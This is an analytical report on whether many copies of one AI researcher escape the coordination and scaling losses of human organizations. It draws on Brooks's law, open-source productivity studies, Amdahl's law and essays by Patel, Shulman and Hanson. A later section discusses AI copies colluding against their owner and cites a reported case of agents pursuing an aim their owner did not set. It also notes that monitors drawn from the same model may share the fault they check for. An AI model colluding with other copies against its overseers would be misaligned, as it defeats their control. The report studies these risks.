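# Whether Copies of an AI Researcher Escape the Diseconomies of Scale of Human Organizations

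## Why large human organizations lose output per person

An organization has diseconomies of scale when its output per unit of input falls as it grows. A company that doubles its engineering staff usually gets less than twice the engineering done, and past some size, adding staff may barely increase output. Managers know the problem best through Brooks's law, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks's 1975 rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

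AI has raised the question again. If AI systems come to do most of the research on building better AI, a company with enough chips could run thousands or millions of them at once. Some writers argue that if these were all copies of one model, they would escape most of the losses that a human organization of that size suffers. Others reply that a ceiling remains, because some work has to happen in sequence and even copies need coordinating. A further objection is that copies make the same mistakes and come up with the same ideas, so the thousandth adds very little. The answer affects whether a given stock of compute should go to one giant project, meaning one organization that directs the compute and shares its results internally, or be divided among several smaller ones.

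A current AI model is defined by its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and the necessary chips can run the model many times at once. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model, with the same weights as every other copy. Copies differ in their context, which is the text and other data a copy is working from at a given moment, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the notes it has made. Two copies can start with the same context, but their contexts diverge once they get different tasks, while their weights stay the same. Human employers have nothing comparable, but this report starts with human organizations because a claim about copies is usually a claim that a particular inefficiency of human organizations disappears or survives.

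### Brooks's argument

Brooks took over development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in 1964. It came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Brooks tried to explain why in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), starting with the man-month itself. Planning in man-months assumes that ten people can do in one month what one person does in ten. That is roughly true of picking cotton, because the pickers don't need to talk to each other.

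Programmers need to communicate with each other, but first each newcomer has to learn the project's technology, goals, overall strategy and plan of work. This learning can't be divided among newcomers, so *The Mythical Man-Month* treats the total training effort as growing in proportion to the number of workers. Hiring also takes existing staff away from their own work, because they have to do the teaching.

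The communication needed among workers can grow faster than their number. If every person has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep in touch. Ten people make 45 pairs and 1,000 people make 499,500, so a hundredfold rise in staff brings an 11,100-fold rise in pairs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) uses the same formula as an upper bound on the links within a group of AI agents.

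Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a team loses 1% of working time to communicating with each colleague. A team of n people then does the work of n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1)) people working alone. Ten people do the work of 9.1, and fifty do the work of 25.5, which is the maximum under this assumption. At 101 members, communication takes up all working time and the team produces nothing.

Real organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. In a hierarchy of 1,000 people where everyone but the head has one superior, the 499,500 possible channels shrink to 999. Brooks recommended a "surgical team," in which a few highly skilled programmers make most of the changes and everyone else supports them.

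Some work is hard to divide among people, however they are organized. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought many software tasks, including debugging, were sequential in the same way. A programmer often cannot find the next fault until someone has fixed the previous one.

Together these steps explain Brooks's law, which states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. When a project slips and the manager adds people, the experienced staff spend time teaching them, the number of communication channels grows, and the tasks that must be done in order take as long as before. The project then slips further, which leads the manager to add more people.

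### Six costs of size

Economists had asked the wider question well before Brooks. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when markets can allocate work, and why one firm does not grow until it does everything. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) restates his point that a firm forms when hiring someone permanently costs less than repeatedly finding the same skills on the market. On Coase's account, the firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. That account requires management to become more expensive or worse as the firm grows, and six costs explain most of why it does.

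1. Onboarding. New people take time to become useful, and they use up the time of those who teach them. The book's *Notes and References* give two rules of thumb from the period: V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought a large project could sustain staff growth of about 30% a year, and F. J. Corbató of MIT told managers to expect a turnover of 20% a year, with every replacement needing training. At 30% a year a project of 100 people needs almost nine years to reach 1,000.

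2. Communication. Workers who do different parts of one job have to keep the parts consistent. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in "The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge" (1992), modelled a team whose members can specialize more narrowly as it grows while the cost of coordinating them rises. They argued that this cost, more often than the size of the market, decides how far specialization goes.

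3. Conflicting goals and loss of control up the hierarchy. Employees have careers and opinions of their own, and every layer of management distorts what passes through it. Oliver Williamson, in "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967), treated the distortion as compounding. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, about 59% of the intention survives five layers.

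4. Duplicated work. Two groups that do not know of each other may solve the same problem. For a factory this hardly matters, since a second car is worth as much as the first. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that research is different: a second blueprint of the same design adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first.

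5. Indivisible work. Where one step needs the result of another, extra workers wait. Brooks's pregnancy is the extreme case, and a long experiment is an ordinary one.

6. Thinner talent. An employer who hires the best candidates first gets weaker ones as hiring expands. This cost comes from the supply of people and would remain in an organization with perfect management.

An organization can often reduce one of these losses only by increasing another. A hierarchy reduces communication but weakens control. Separate teams with separate code need fewer meetings but are more likely to build the same thing twice. Onboarding slows a project mainly while it is growing, and afterward only when staff are replaced, whereas communication and indivisible work limit output for as long as the project lasts.

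### The parallelization exponent

Growth economists compress all this into one number. Charles Jones did so in 1995, with duplicated research in mind, and much of the later work on AI uses his notation. Let N be the number of researchers who work at the same time, and let the effective research effort they produce be N^λ. The power λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. At λ = 1 there is no loss and twice the researchers give twice the effort. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by the square root of 2, or 1.41, and it takes four times the researchers to double it. Output per person is N^(λ − 1), so at λ = 0.5 that fourfold increase also halves what each researcher contributes. Small differences in λ turn into large ones when N grows a great deal:

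| λ | Effort after doubling N | Effort after 100 times N | Effort after 10,000 times N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.19 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 0.75 | × 1.68 | × 32 | × 1,000 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 100 | × 10,000 |

Williamson's compounding losses also imply a value of λ, though he did not put it in these terms. If each manager has s subordinates and each layer carries out a fraction α of what the layer above wanted, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of N and the surviving effort is N^λ, where λ = 1 + ln α / ln s. With seven subordinates per manager and α = 0.9, λ is about 0.95. For loss of control alone to lower λ to 0.5, each layer would have to lose 62% of what it received. So if research organizations have a λ near 0.5, loss of control is unlikely to be the main reason.

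The formula omits a possible ceiling on output. N^λ keeps rising as N grows, however slowly, while the output of the fully connected team with the 1% tax peaked at fifty people. Trammell argues that research has such a ceiling at any given moment, set by the tools for dividing and recombining work. He also distinguishes between the loss from working in parallel and the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. Both slow progress, and anyone who estimates λ by comparing a small research field of the past with a large one of today mixes the two.

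### How well Brooks's law has held up

Brooks called his own law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an outrageous oversimplification. It is hard to test directly because companies rarely run the same late project both with and without extra staff. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick used a computer simulation instead. Their *Software Project Dynamics* (1991) models how hiring, training, communication, errors and schedule pressure affect one another, and compares the outcomes of adding people at different points. In their model, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. People who joined early did much less harm than people who joined near the end.

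A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Ten people have 30 person-months of work left and will finish in three months. The deadline is in two, so the manager adds five people. Suppose the newcomers need a month of training and each takes up half of one veteran's time. The team does 7.5 person-months of work in the first month and 15 in the second, and the remaining 7.5 take another half-month. The project finishes after 2.5 months, late but sooner than it would have without the new staff, and uses 37.5 person-months instead of 30. Now suppose the training lasts two months and each newcomer takes up all of one veteran's time. The project then finishes after 3.3 months, later than it would have without the new staff, and the total rises to 50 person-months. The result depends on how long the training takes and who does it. A simulation cannot settle that, since its builders have to choose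 those inputs, but it does show that Brooks's mechanism can operate without making the project later.

It is easier to test the broader claim that people in larger teams each produce less, whether or not their project is late. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, after the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that individual output falls as a group grows. Open-source software projects provide a lot of data on it, because the hosting site GitHub records who changed which lines of code and when, in saved batches called commits. Two groups with ties to ETH Zurich analyzed such records and reached opposite conclusions.

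Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, examined 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They split each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of developers active in it. On average, output grew as the 4/3 power of the number of developers (λ > 1 in the terms used above), so a group twice the size produced about 2.5 times as much.

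They proposed two mechanisms. One is that commits prompt further commits, as when a new function lets other people build on it or a flaw attracts someone who can fix it. The other is that a few developers do most of the work, and a bigger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of people with more than r commits falls off as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1, total output grows as the number of developers to the power 1/μ. For the Apache web server they measured a μ of 0.92, which would give an exponent of about 1.09, but output grew with an exponent of about 1.5. Uneven talent alone does not seem to account for the Apache result. To the extent that it explains rising returns elsewhere, it would not produce them among copies of one model, which are all equally able.

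Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer answered in 2016 with a study of 58 projects, more than 580,000 commits and more than 30,000 developers. They chose projects with more than 50 active developers and measured output by the number of characters changed. They also defined the team differently, counting anyone who had committed in the past 295 days, because a developer silent for longer had less than a 10% chance of coming back. Maillart and Sornette report that output per team member in this study fell as team size to the power −0.75 when measured in commits and −0.86 when measured in characters. Total output therefore grows only as the 0.25 or 0.14 power of team size, so doubling the team adds between 10% and 19%. The fit was loose, and Scholtes and his colleagues warned against using it to predict a given team's productivity.

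Maillart and Sornette replied that the two results need not conflict. Of the 164 projects in the first study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, and output per person rose with team size only up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time. Beyond that, total output grew roughly in line with headcount. On this reading, small teams gain from adding people, and the second study had looked only at large teams.

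Differences in project size mostly don't explain why Sornette found rising returns and Scholtes found falling ones. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) ran each group's method on the other group's projects. Sornette's method found rising returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 large projects, and Scholtes's method found falling returns in 130 of 159 of Sornette's mostly small ones. The results depended on the method, and Gut and Goldman found a bias in each. They could reproduce Sornette's averages only by discarding every period whose slope failed a significance test. The test checks whether a slope differs from zero, so this filter removes flat slopes and keeps steep ones. Without it, the number of projects with falling returns rises from 4 to 30. Scholtes's method is biased because many projects begin on GitHub when one or two people upload code they wrote earlier,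 which makes tiny teams look enormously productive. When Gut and Goldman left out the first 330 days of each project, Scholtes's method found rising returns in 76 projects instead of 29. With both corrections, and both methods run on all the projects, the shares of projects with rising returns still differed by 49 percentage points, compared with 99 in the original papers.

Part of what remains probably comes from how a team is defined. Counting the people active over five days gives a larger team in busy weeks, when everyone also commits more, and that alone can produce rising returns. Counting over 295 days can bias the result the other way, because someone who sent in one small fix counts as much as a full-time maintainer. But when Scholtes and his colleagues repeated their analysis without the one-time contributors, returns still fell.

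The most careful of these studies, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), shares three authors with the side that found falling returns. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues sampled 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 members, spread across that range so that neither small nor large teams would dominate. They merged the accounts of developers who used several names, dropped the largest and smallest commits to remove imported code, and measured output in eight ways. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures. Based on team size alone, their slopes imply that doubling a team lowers output per member by 13% to 21%. The drop was 22% to 30% when they compared teams whose members had the same number of collaborators and edited other people's code equally often. The trend is less clear for very small teams, and there were hints of a best size on two of the eight measures, 7 people on one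 and 19 on the other.

Converted into exponents for total output, the three studies look like this:

| Study | Exponent | Doubling the team multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | about 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 0.14 to 0.25 | 1.10 to 1.19 |
| Gote and colleagues, team size alone | 0.66 to 0.80 | 1.58 to 1.74 |
| Gote and colleagues, same pattern of collaboration | 0.48 to 0.64 | 1.40 to 1.56 |

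The third row comes closest to what λ means, because growth changes how a team's members work together, and λ includes the effect of that change. It is still a correlation, and team size alone explained at most 13% of the variation in output per person. It also describes volunteers and employees writing code, where every commit counts as output even if nobody needed it, whereas a second solution to a solved research problem adds nothing. If anything, 0.66 to 0.80 is too high for researchers.

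The evidence points to coordination as the cause. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer found in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) that developers get much less done when they edit code that belongs to someone else, which happens more in projects where many people share the same files. In the 2022 data, too, teams whose members more often edited one another's code produced less per person. This loss is a measurable form of the communication overhead Brooks described, and it depends on how a project divides its code as well as on how many people it has.

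Data from commercial software are less clear. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Lavazza and colleagues of an industry database in which most kinds of project showed no statistically reliable effect of scale. But Java and Visual Basic projects showed economies of scale, and projects in the older language PL/I showed diseconomies. Gut and Goldman also cite work by Murić and colleagues on GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where returns rose with team size, though less so past ten people. In the most productive teams, a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally, much as in Brooks's surgical team.

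## The view that copies remove these costs

Many of the costs of a large organization arise because its workers are separate people. Each has to learn the job, find out what the others are doing and have some reason to care about the result. An employer who could copy a trained worker, memory included, would avoid much of this. Writers developed this idea by considering brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce a person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favor groups of copies whose members were willing to be deleted for the good of the group. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson called all the copies of one person a clan and expected its members to trust one another more than people trust their families or identical twins.

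The fullest version of this view for AI comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management. These AIs can do basically anything a human can, so the essay is not a forecast about current models. He thinks most people ask how smart each AI will be and overlook what a group of AIs gains from being copyable. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

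### The six costs when the workers are copies

Copying an AI researcher almost completely removes the need for onboarding and the drop in average talent that comes with hiring more people. It could also reduce communication overhead, conflicting goals and duplicated work, though by how much is uncertain. It does not speed up work that can't be divided among researchers.

The case is strongest for onboarding. A company that hires 1,000 people has to train each of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, pointed out that a company with 100 million automated researchers, far more than it could train individually, could teach one and then copy it. Since training costs the same however many copies are made, Patel expects firms to spend much more on it than they would on training any single employee. Each AI might get the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field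 and detailed knowledge of every system the company runs.

Copying also lets employers choose among trainees after training them. Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little, because they can train many and copy the best one. Shulman imagines controlled experiments in which thousands or millions of copies of one emulation each get a different education, and the best performers become the templates for the next generation. Schools can't run that experiment because no two pupils start out the same.

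In the earlier toy calculation, a late team of ten took on five trainees and still missed its two-month deadline. Five copies of a team member who already knows the project need no training, so nobody has to take time away from the work to teach them. If the work divides cleanly, the team of fifteen finishes the remaining 30 person-months of work in two months. Brooks's law then no longer applies, at least as far as it depends on training.

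The developer still has to give copies of a language model knowledge of the project, either by training it into the weights or by starting every copy with the same notes and files in its context. Shulman described a similar method for emulations, in which one emulation learns the background to a task, saves its state, and supplies a fresh copy for each subtask. In both cases the knowledge dates from the moment of copying. A copy started from Monday's saved state lacks what the others found on Tuesday, so some of the time saved on training goes to keeping the copies up to date.

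Copying would keep talent from thinning as an organization grows, because the hundred-thousandth copy is exactly as able as the first. Patel imagines a Google with a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the best-known engineers to have worked there. The company would pay only for the compute they use. A separate objection is that many copies of one engineer might not produce enough different ideas.

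An employer could also copy a whole team. Patel suggests copying small groups that have already proved themselves, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and setting the copies to work on a thousand projects at once. The members of a copied team already know who does what, which individual copies still have to work out. If the projects are independent, the teams don't need to talk to each other and output rises in proportion to the number of teams, so λ is 1. Only in this case do constant returns follow directly from copying. But this does little to support the case for one giant organization, because the teams could work just as well as separate firms.

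Communication creates two problems, misunderstanding and volume, and copying mainly helps with the first. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, traced misunderstandings to the different concepts that people attach to the same words. Copies of one mind have very similar concepts, so they should need fewer explanations. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to share context and perhaps read one another's internal states. Patel expects models to exchange such states directly instead of text, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." In a footnote, he questions whether this is an improvement, because fitting a message into a limited number of symbols may force the sender to work out what matters.

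Copies that understand each other perfectly still have to find out what the others have learned. Suppose 10,000 copies each write a 500-word summary of their day. A copy would have to read five million words a day to keep up, and if every copy did so, they would read 50 billion words in total. With ten times as many copies, the total would be a hundred times larger.

Patel's answer to this is merging, in which a central AI would send out copies of itself and absorb what they learned. Patel calls this AI mega-Sundar, after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. Pichai learns about the company from meetings, dashboards and filtered reports, while mega-Sundar might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Merging could also reduce the work of sharing daily summaries. If a system processes the 10,000 reports once and gives every copy the updated weights, the work grows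 in proportion to the number of copies instead of its square.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton says that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. This works because the copies start with the same weights, so a change to a given weight means the same thing in every copy. Brains have no matching weights to average, which is why human teaching is so slow. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, summarizing Hinton's 2025 lecture, says this method makes digital minds millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

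Hinton's example is model training, where pooling of this kind is routine. It is much less clear that pooling would work for copies that have spent weeks on different jobs. During training, copies each process a small batch of data, combine their changes and continue from identical weights, so their weights never differ much. A model at work usually has fixed weights, and what a copy learns stays in its context. Patel suggests using written summaries, shared internal representations or targeted edits to the weights instead of relying on plain averaging. Hanson had raised a more basic doubt in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman. He wrote that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine all their adaptations in one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist.

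Conflicting goals and loss of control should shrink if the managers are copies too. Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so Patel would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Sundar Pichai, which could plan every product and review every code change. These managers would have no separate careers to think about, and their judgment would be no worse than the chief executive's. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson to make a similar point about all members of a group. In a large group, one person's contribution hardly affects the result, so self-interested members leave the work to others. Minds without self-interest would not do this, so the group would not need a system to prevent it.

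Williamson's model of hierarchy gives a rough estimate of the gain from better managers. In an organization of 200,000 with seven subordinates per manager and a 10% loss at each layer, about half of the original intention survives the six or so layers. Managers who lost nothing would therefore roughly double the effective effort. That would be a huge gain for a company, but if λ were 0.7 at this size, the full loss from working in parallel would be a factor of 39. For copies to remove most of that loss, most of the gain must come from something other than obedient managers.

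Copies could avoid some duplicated work by checking what others have already tried. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to have thought deeply about every experiment their lab had ever run, and to learn from all their copies in parallel. This would keep them from unknowingly repeating work. It would help less when two copies start at the same time, with the same weights and similar notes, and both choose the idea that looks most promising. A manager can assign them different ideas, but that takes coordination.

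Indivisible work is the only one of these costs that copying doesn't reduce. A week-long experiment takes a week no matter how many copies are waiting for the result. Faster copies can shorten the thinking between experiments, but so could a single fast researcher. Aschenbrenner imagined 100 million researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. He argued that this roughly millionfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times faster, and he called that figure conservative, if anything. He did not go higher mainly because the chips available for experiments do not multiply along with the researchers. Ten times the progress from a million times the effort corresponds to an exponent of 1/6, or about 0.17. This is not an estimate of λ for copies, since it includes the shortage of chips, but even Aschenbrenner, an optimist, did not assume anything close to constant returns.

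### One large saving, or no limit at all

These arguments can support a modest claim, that copies bring a large, one-time reduction in coordination costs, or a strong claim, that an organization of copies has no diseconomies of scale at any size.

In the earlier example of a fully connected team, output peaked at fifty people. If copying cuts the time lost to each colleague a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the peak moves to about 5,000 workers doing the work of 2,500. Adding workers beyond that point still reduces output, as it would with any loss above zero.

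Few real organizations are fully connected, so N^λ is a fairer test. Suppose that λ is 0.5 for human researchers. Suppose also that on the modest claim copies lose nothing up to 1,000 workers and then follow the human exponent. Effective research effort, measured in researchers working alone, would be:

| Workers | Humans | Copies, modest claim | Copies, strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
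| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 |

With a million workers, copies would produce about 32 times the effort of the human organization on the modest claim and about 1,000 times on the strong claim. But beyond 1,000 workers, doubling their number adds 41% to effort on the modest claim, the same as for humans, and 100% on the strong claim. A company deciding where to put its next chips needs to know this return to further growth, which a large one-time saving doesn't change.

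Patel's essay comes closest to the strong claim, but it is a thought experiment and doesn't measure how coordination costs change with the number of copies. He describes AIs that can "perfectly mind meld" with one another from the bottom of the company to the top, and a firm that properly considers everything its millions of copies know. If that were true, size would hardly matter. Sotala lists perfect cooperation and better communication as potential advantages of digital minds, and says that both depend on how easy those minds are to understand and modify.

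Shulman suggested that an employer could avoid fatigue by saving an emulation at its most productive moment, running a copy for an hour and then starting again from the saved state. He thought this might act like a "one-time flat multiplier" of output, a phrase that also suits the modest claim. He expected more from repeatedly improving the template. That would make every copy better at its job, but it would not by itself change how output scales with the number of copies.

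Hanson defends a version of the modest claim. He expects emulation firms to be larger and better managed than today's, and to put more effort into coordination. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he grants that copies of one well-trained worker would coordinate a bit better, but sees no particular reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales. He points to biology and history, where the parts of one brain or the members of one team share values much more than the members of a species or a nation do, even though large groups would gain a great deal from coordinating, above all in war. He also argues that property rights, contracts and trade can cheaply provide most of the gains Shulman expected from shared values. This argument is weaker inside a research organization, because colleagues don't usually trade with each other, and Coase explained firms by arguing that markets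 are sometimes the more expensive way to organize work.

The modest claim is easy to accept for onboarding and talent, since each copy starts with the original's knowledge and skills. The strong claim holds only if every cost that grows faster than the number of copies disappears. Identical weights do not reduce how much copies have to tell each other, so the strong claim depends heavily on whether copies that have done different jobs can merge what they learned.

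### Whether identical weights give identical aims

The argument from shared goals is that a model's weights determine what it pursues, so copies with the same weights should all pursue the same thing. An organization of copies should therefore not need the bonuses and supervision that human employees need. Shulman, who made the argument more carefully than most, wrote that copies of a saved emulation would share its motives and loyalties at first, but that experience might change them later. He proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

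Restarting copies that have drifted suits language models better than emulations. Experience changes an emulation itself, but it usually changes only a language model's context. Starting again with a fresh context therefore removes any drift and loses only what the copy had learned but not written down.

But the weights are better understood as a rule for responding to a context than as a list of aims. *Context as a Resource* (2026) models every copy as drawing its output from the same probability distribution, conditional on its own context. In this model, any difference in what two copies can do comes from their contexts. Differences in aims can arise in the same way. If a manager tells one copy to make a training program faster and another to keep it free of bugs, the two have reason to disagree about the same change to the code, as two human engineers with those jobs would. A single model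 playing several roles can also slip out of them over a long exchange and drift from its initial goals, according to *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025).

Goals can conflict even when they are worded identically. Two applicants for one job may both have the goal "that I get the job," but only one can succeed. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, because what it refers to depends on who holds it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's goals are indexical, in which case its copies are separate agents and the success of one does not matter to another. Whether this is so depends partly on what a model treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several possibilities, including the model's weights and its goal. If a model identifies with either of these, another running copy could be the same self. Having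 the same weights does not determine which self-concept a copy acts on.

An experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows how strongly a model's willingness to help can depend on its context. Each player in the game can either collect its own reward or pay to uncover a hidden danger in the other player's decision. In the most controlled version, Malenfant used a scripted partner and varied the model's share of the team's reward. Helping was always better for the team, but below a certain share the model earned more by not helping. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below that share and always helped just above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where helping cost it more than it gained, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although all three models understood the payoffs perfectly.

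Sol's weights were the same throughout and only the payoffs in its context differed, so the experiment shows that one set of weights can produce both a helpful and an unhelpful colleague. It does not show how copies treat one another, because the partner was a script. The contrast with Fable suggests that some models will cooperate even when their assigned payoff favors not cooperating.

A company could respond by instructing every copy to maximize the result for the whole company. Employers can tell people this too, but it may work with copies, and much of the office politics would then disappear. Each copy would still have to know what the instruction means for its own task. Someone has to break the common aim into subtasks, and each subtask needs its own measure of success, which may not quite match the common aim. *Shulman On Superorgs* argues more generally that minds with perfectly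 matched values can still coordinate badly.

The firm Patel describes does not fit the premise that all copies have identical weights. Distilled copies do much of its work. These are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one and, in this firm, specialized for particular jobs. Their weights differ from mega-Sundar's and from one another's. They may well inherit mega-Sundar's aims, but that depends on how well the distillation went, and somebody has to check whether they did.

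### When the shared aim is not the owner's

However, the strong claim would be right about this cost if the managers and workers were all copies that shared a single model's aim. Williamson's losses would then stop compounding from layer to layer, because the loss would happen only once, between the owner and the model, however large the organization became.

The drawback is that any fault in the model's aim is then present in every worker and manager. Employees with their own aims are expensive to manage, but they also protect the owner, because some will object to things that others go along with.

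Patel says his firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which people pursue their own ends instead of their employer's, but later in the essay he describes a more intense version of it, between AIs that know everything about the company and shareholders who know roughly nothing. Hanson expects nepotism within clans of emulations to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, and expects that suppressing it will require strong policies. The trust that makes copies easy to coordinate could therefore also help them act against their employer. Agents have already collaborated on an aim their owner did not set. Greenblatt (2026) reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on an August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research.

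An owner who can't simply trust the copies' aims has to test the copies. Shulman proposed exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of an emulation's software. Copying saves money here too, because one round of tests covers every copy made from the same saved state. But the tests include only the situations the testers thought of, and a million copies at work will meet many others, so the owner has to keep monitoring them, at a cost that grows with the amount of work they do. More copies of the same model would be cheap monitors, but they may share the fault they are supposed to detect.

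## The view that serial work and coordination still set a ceiling

Copies that need no training and share one aim still have to wait for results their work depends on, divide the work among themselves, and combine what they produce. Some economists and AI researchers conclude that a research project can use only a limited number of copies at a time, however cheap the copies become.

### Amdahl's law

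The simplest version of this argument comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. Suppose a share s of a job has to be done in sequence and N workers divide the rest evenly. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N of the time a single worker would need, so the speed-up is 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 5% of a research project is sequential, 1,000 copies finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy. No number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% takes as long as before. Better coordination would not raise these figures, which already leave out any time lost to coordination.

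The exponent λ implies no such limit, as a comparison with λ at 0.5 shows:

| Copies | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 | Speed-up with 5% sequential work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20.0 |

Amdahl's law gives the better result up to about 360 copies and a much worse one after that. The exponent fitted to the right-hand column is 0.84 between one copy and ten, 0.39 between ten and 100, and 0.07 between 100 and 1,000. So a λ measured on small teams can be far too high for large ones. The GitHub studies stopped at teams of about 1,700 people, but an AI company might run millions of copies.

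Amdahl's formula describes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the sequential part still fills 5% of the schedule and the rest of the work grows with the number of workers, 1,000 copies do about 950 times as much as one copy in the same time. Gustafson's assumption fits a company with a thousand independent projects better than a field where each result builds on the last, because running more projects at once does not make the next result in a sequence come sooner.

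Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that scientific insights form a chain, each depending on the one before. If these insights make up 10% of scientific labor and the other 90% is routine, no number of AI agents can speed science up more than tenfold. Liang uses this to explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than months. But with a tenfold speed-up, a century of work would still take ten years, the slow end of that range, and the 90% figure is an assumption.

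### Trammell's ceiling

How much of a project has to happen in sequence depends partly on the available tools. Trammell models this in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to lower a robot factory's production costs. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, so no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools and methods that let more work happen at the same time. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many agents.

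In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that parallelization technology can absorb. Suppose a laboratory's tools can keep 50,000 copies usefully busy. If it has 20,000 copies, adding more speeds up its research, but with 200,000 it progresses no faster than it would with 50,000.

This differs from the claim that λ is below 1, which only means that each addition to research effort contributes less than the last. Under Trammell's ceiling, no number of researchers can get past the limit until the company improves its tools. The two claims could both be true if returns diminish up to the ceiling and stop there.

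Trammell expects two bottlenecks in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Training a model is a long series of computations, each starting from the previous result. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so four runs of that length that build on one another take at least a year.

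A laboratory cannot avoid serial work by trying every possibility at once. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters (numerical weights), each a single bit. There would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to decide what to try next.

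The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping work, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell concedes that copies may be much better at this than people, because they can start with identical weights and contexts and share code and experiment logs. He thinks switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number who can work together. There would still be a ceiling, though a higher one, which is close to the modest claim about copies.

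Trammell believes the ceiling has seldom mattered so far, because parallelization technology improved fast enough to keep up with a slowly growing number of researchers. If he is right, past data contain little information about where the ceiling is.

### What takeoff models assume about λ

Takeoff models estimate how much AI progress would speed up once AI does the research. Many of them use the equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

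dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

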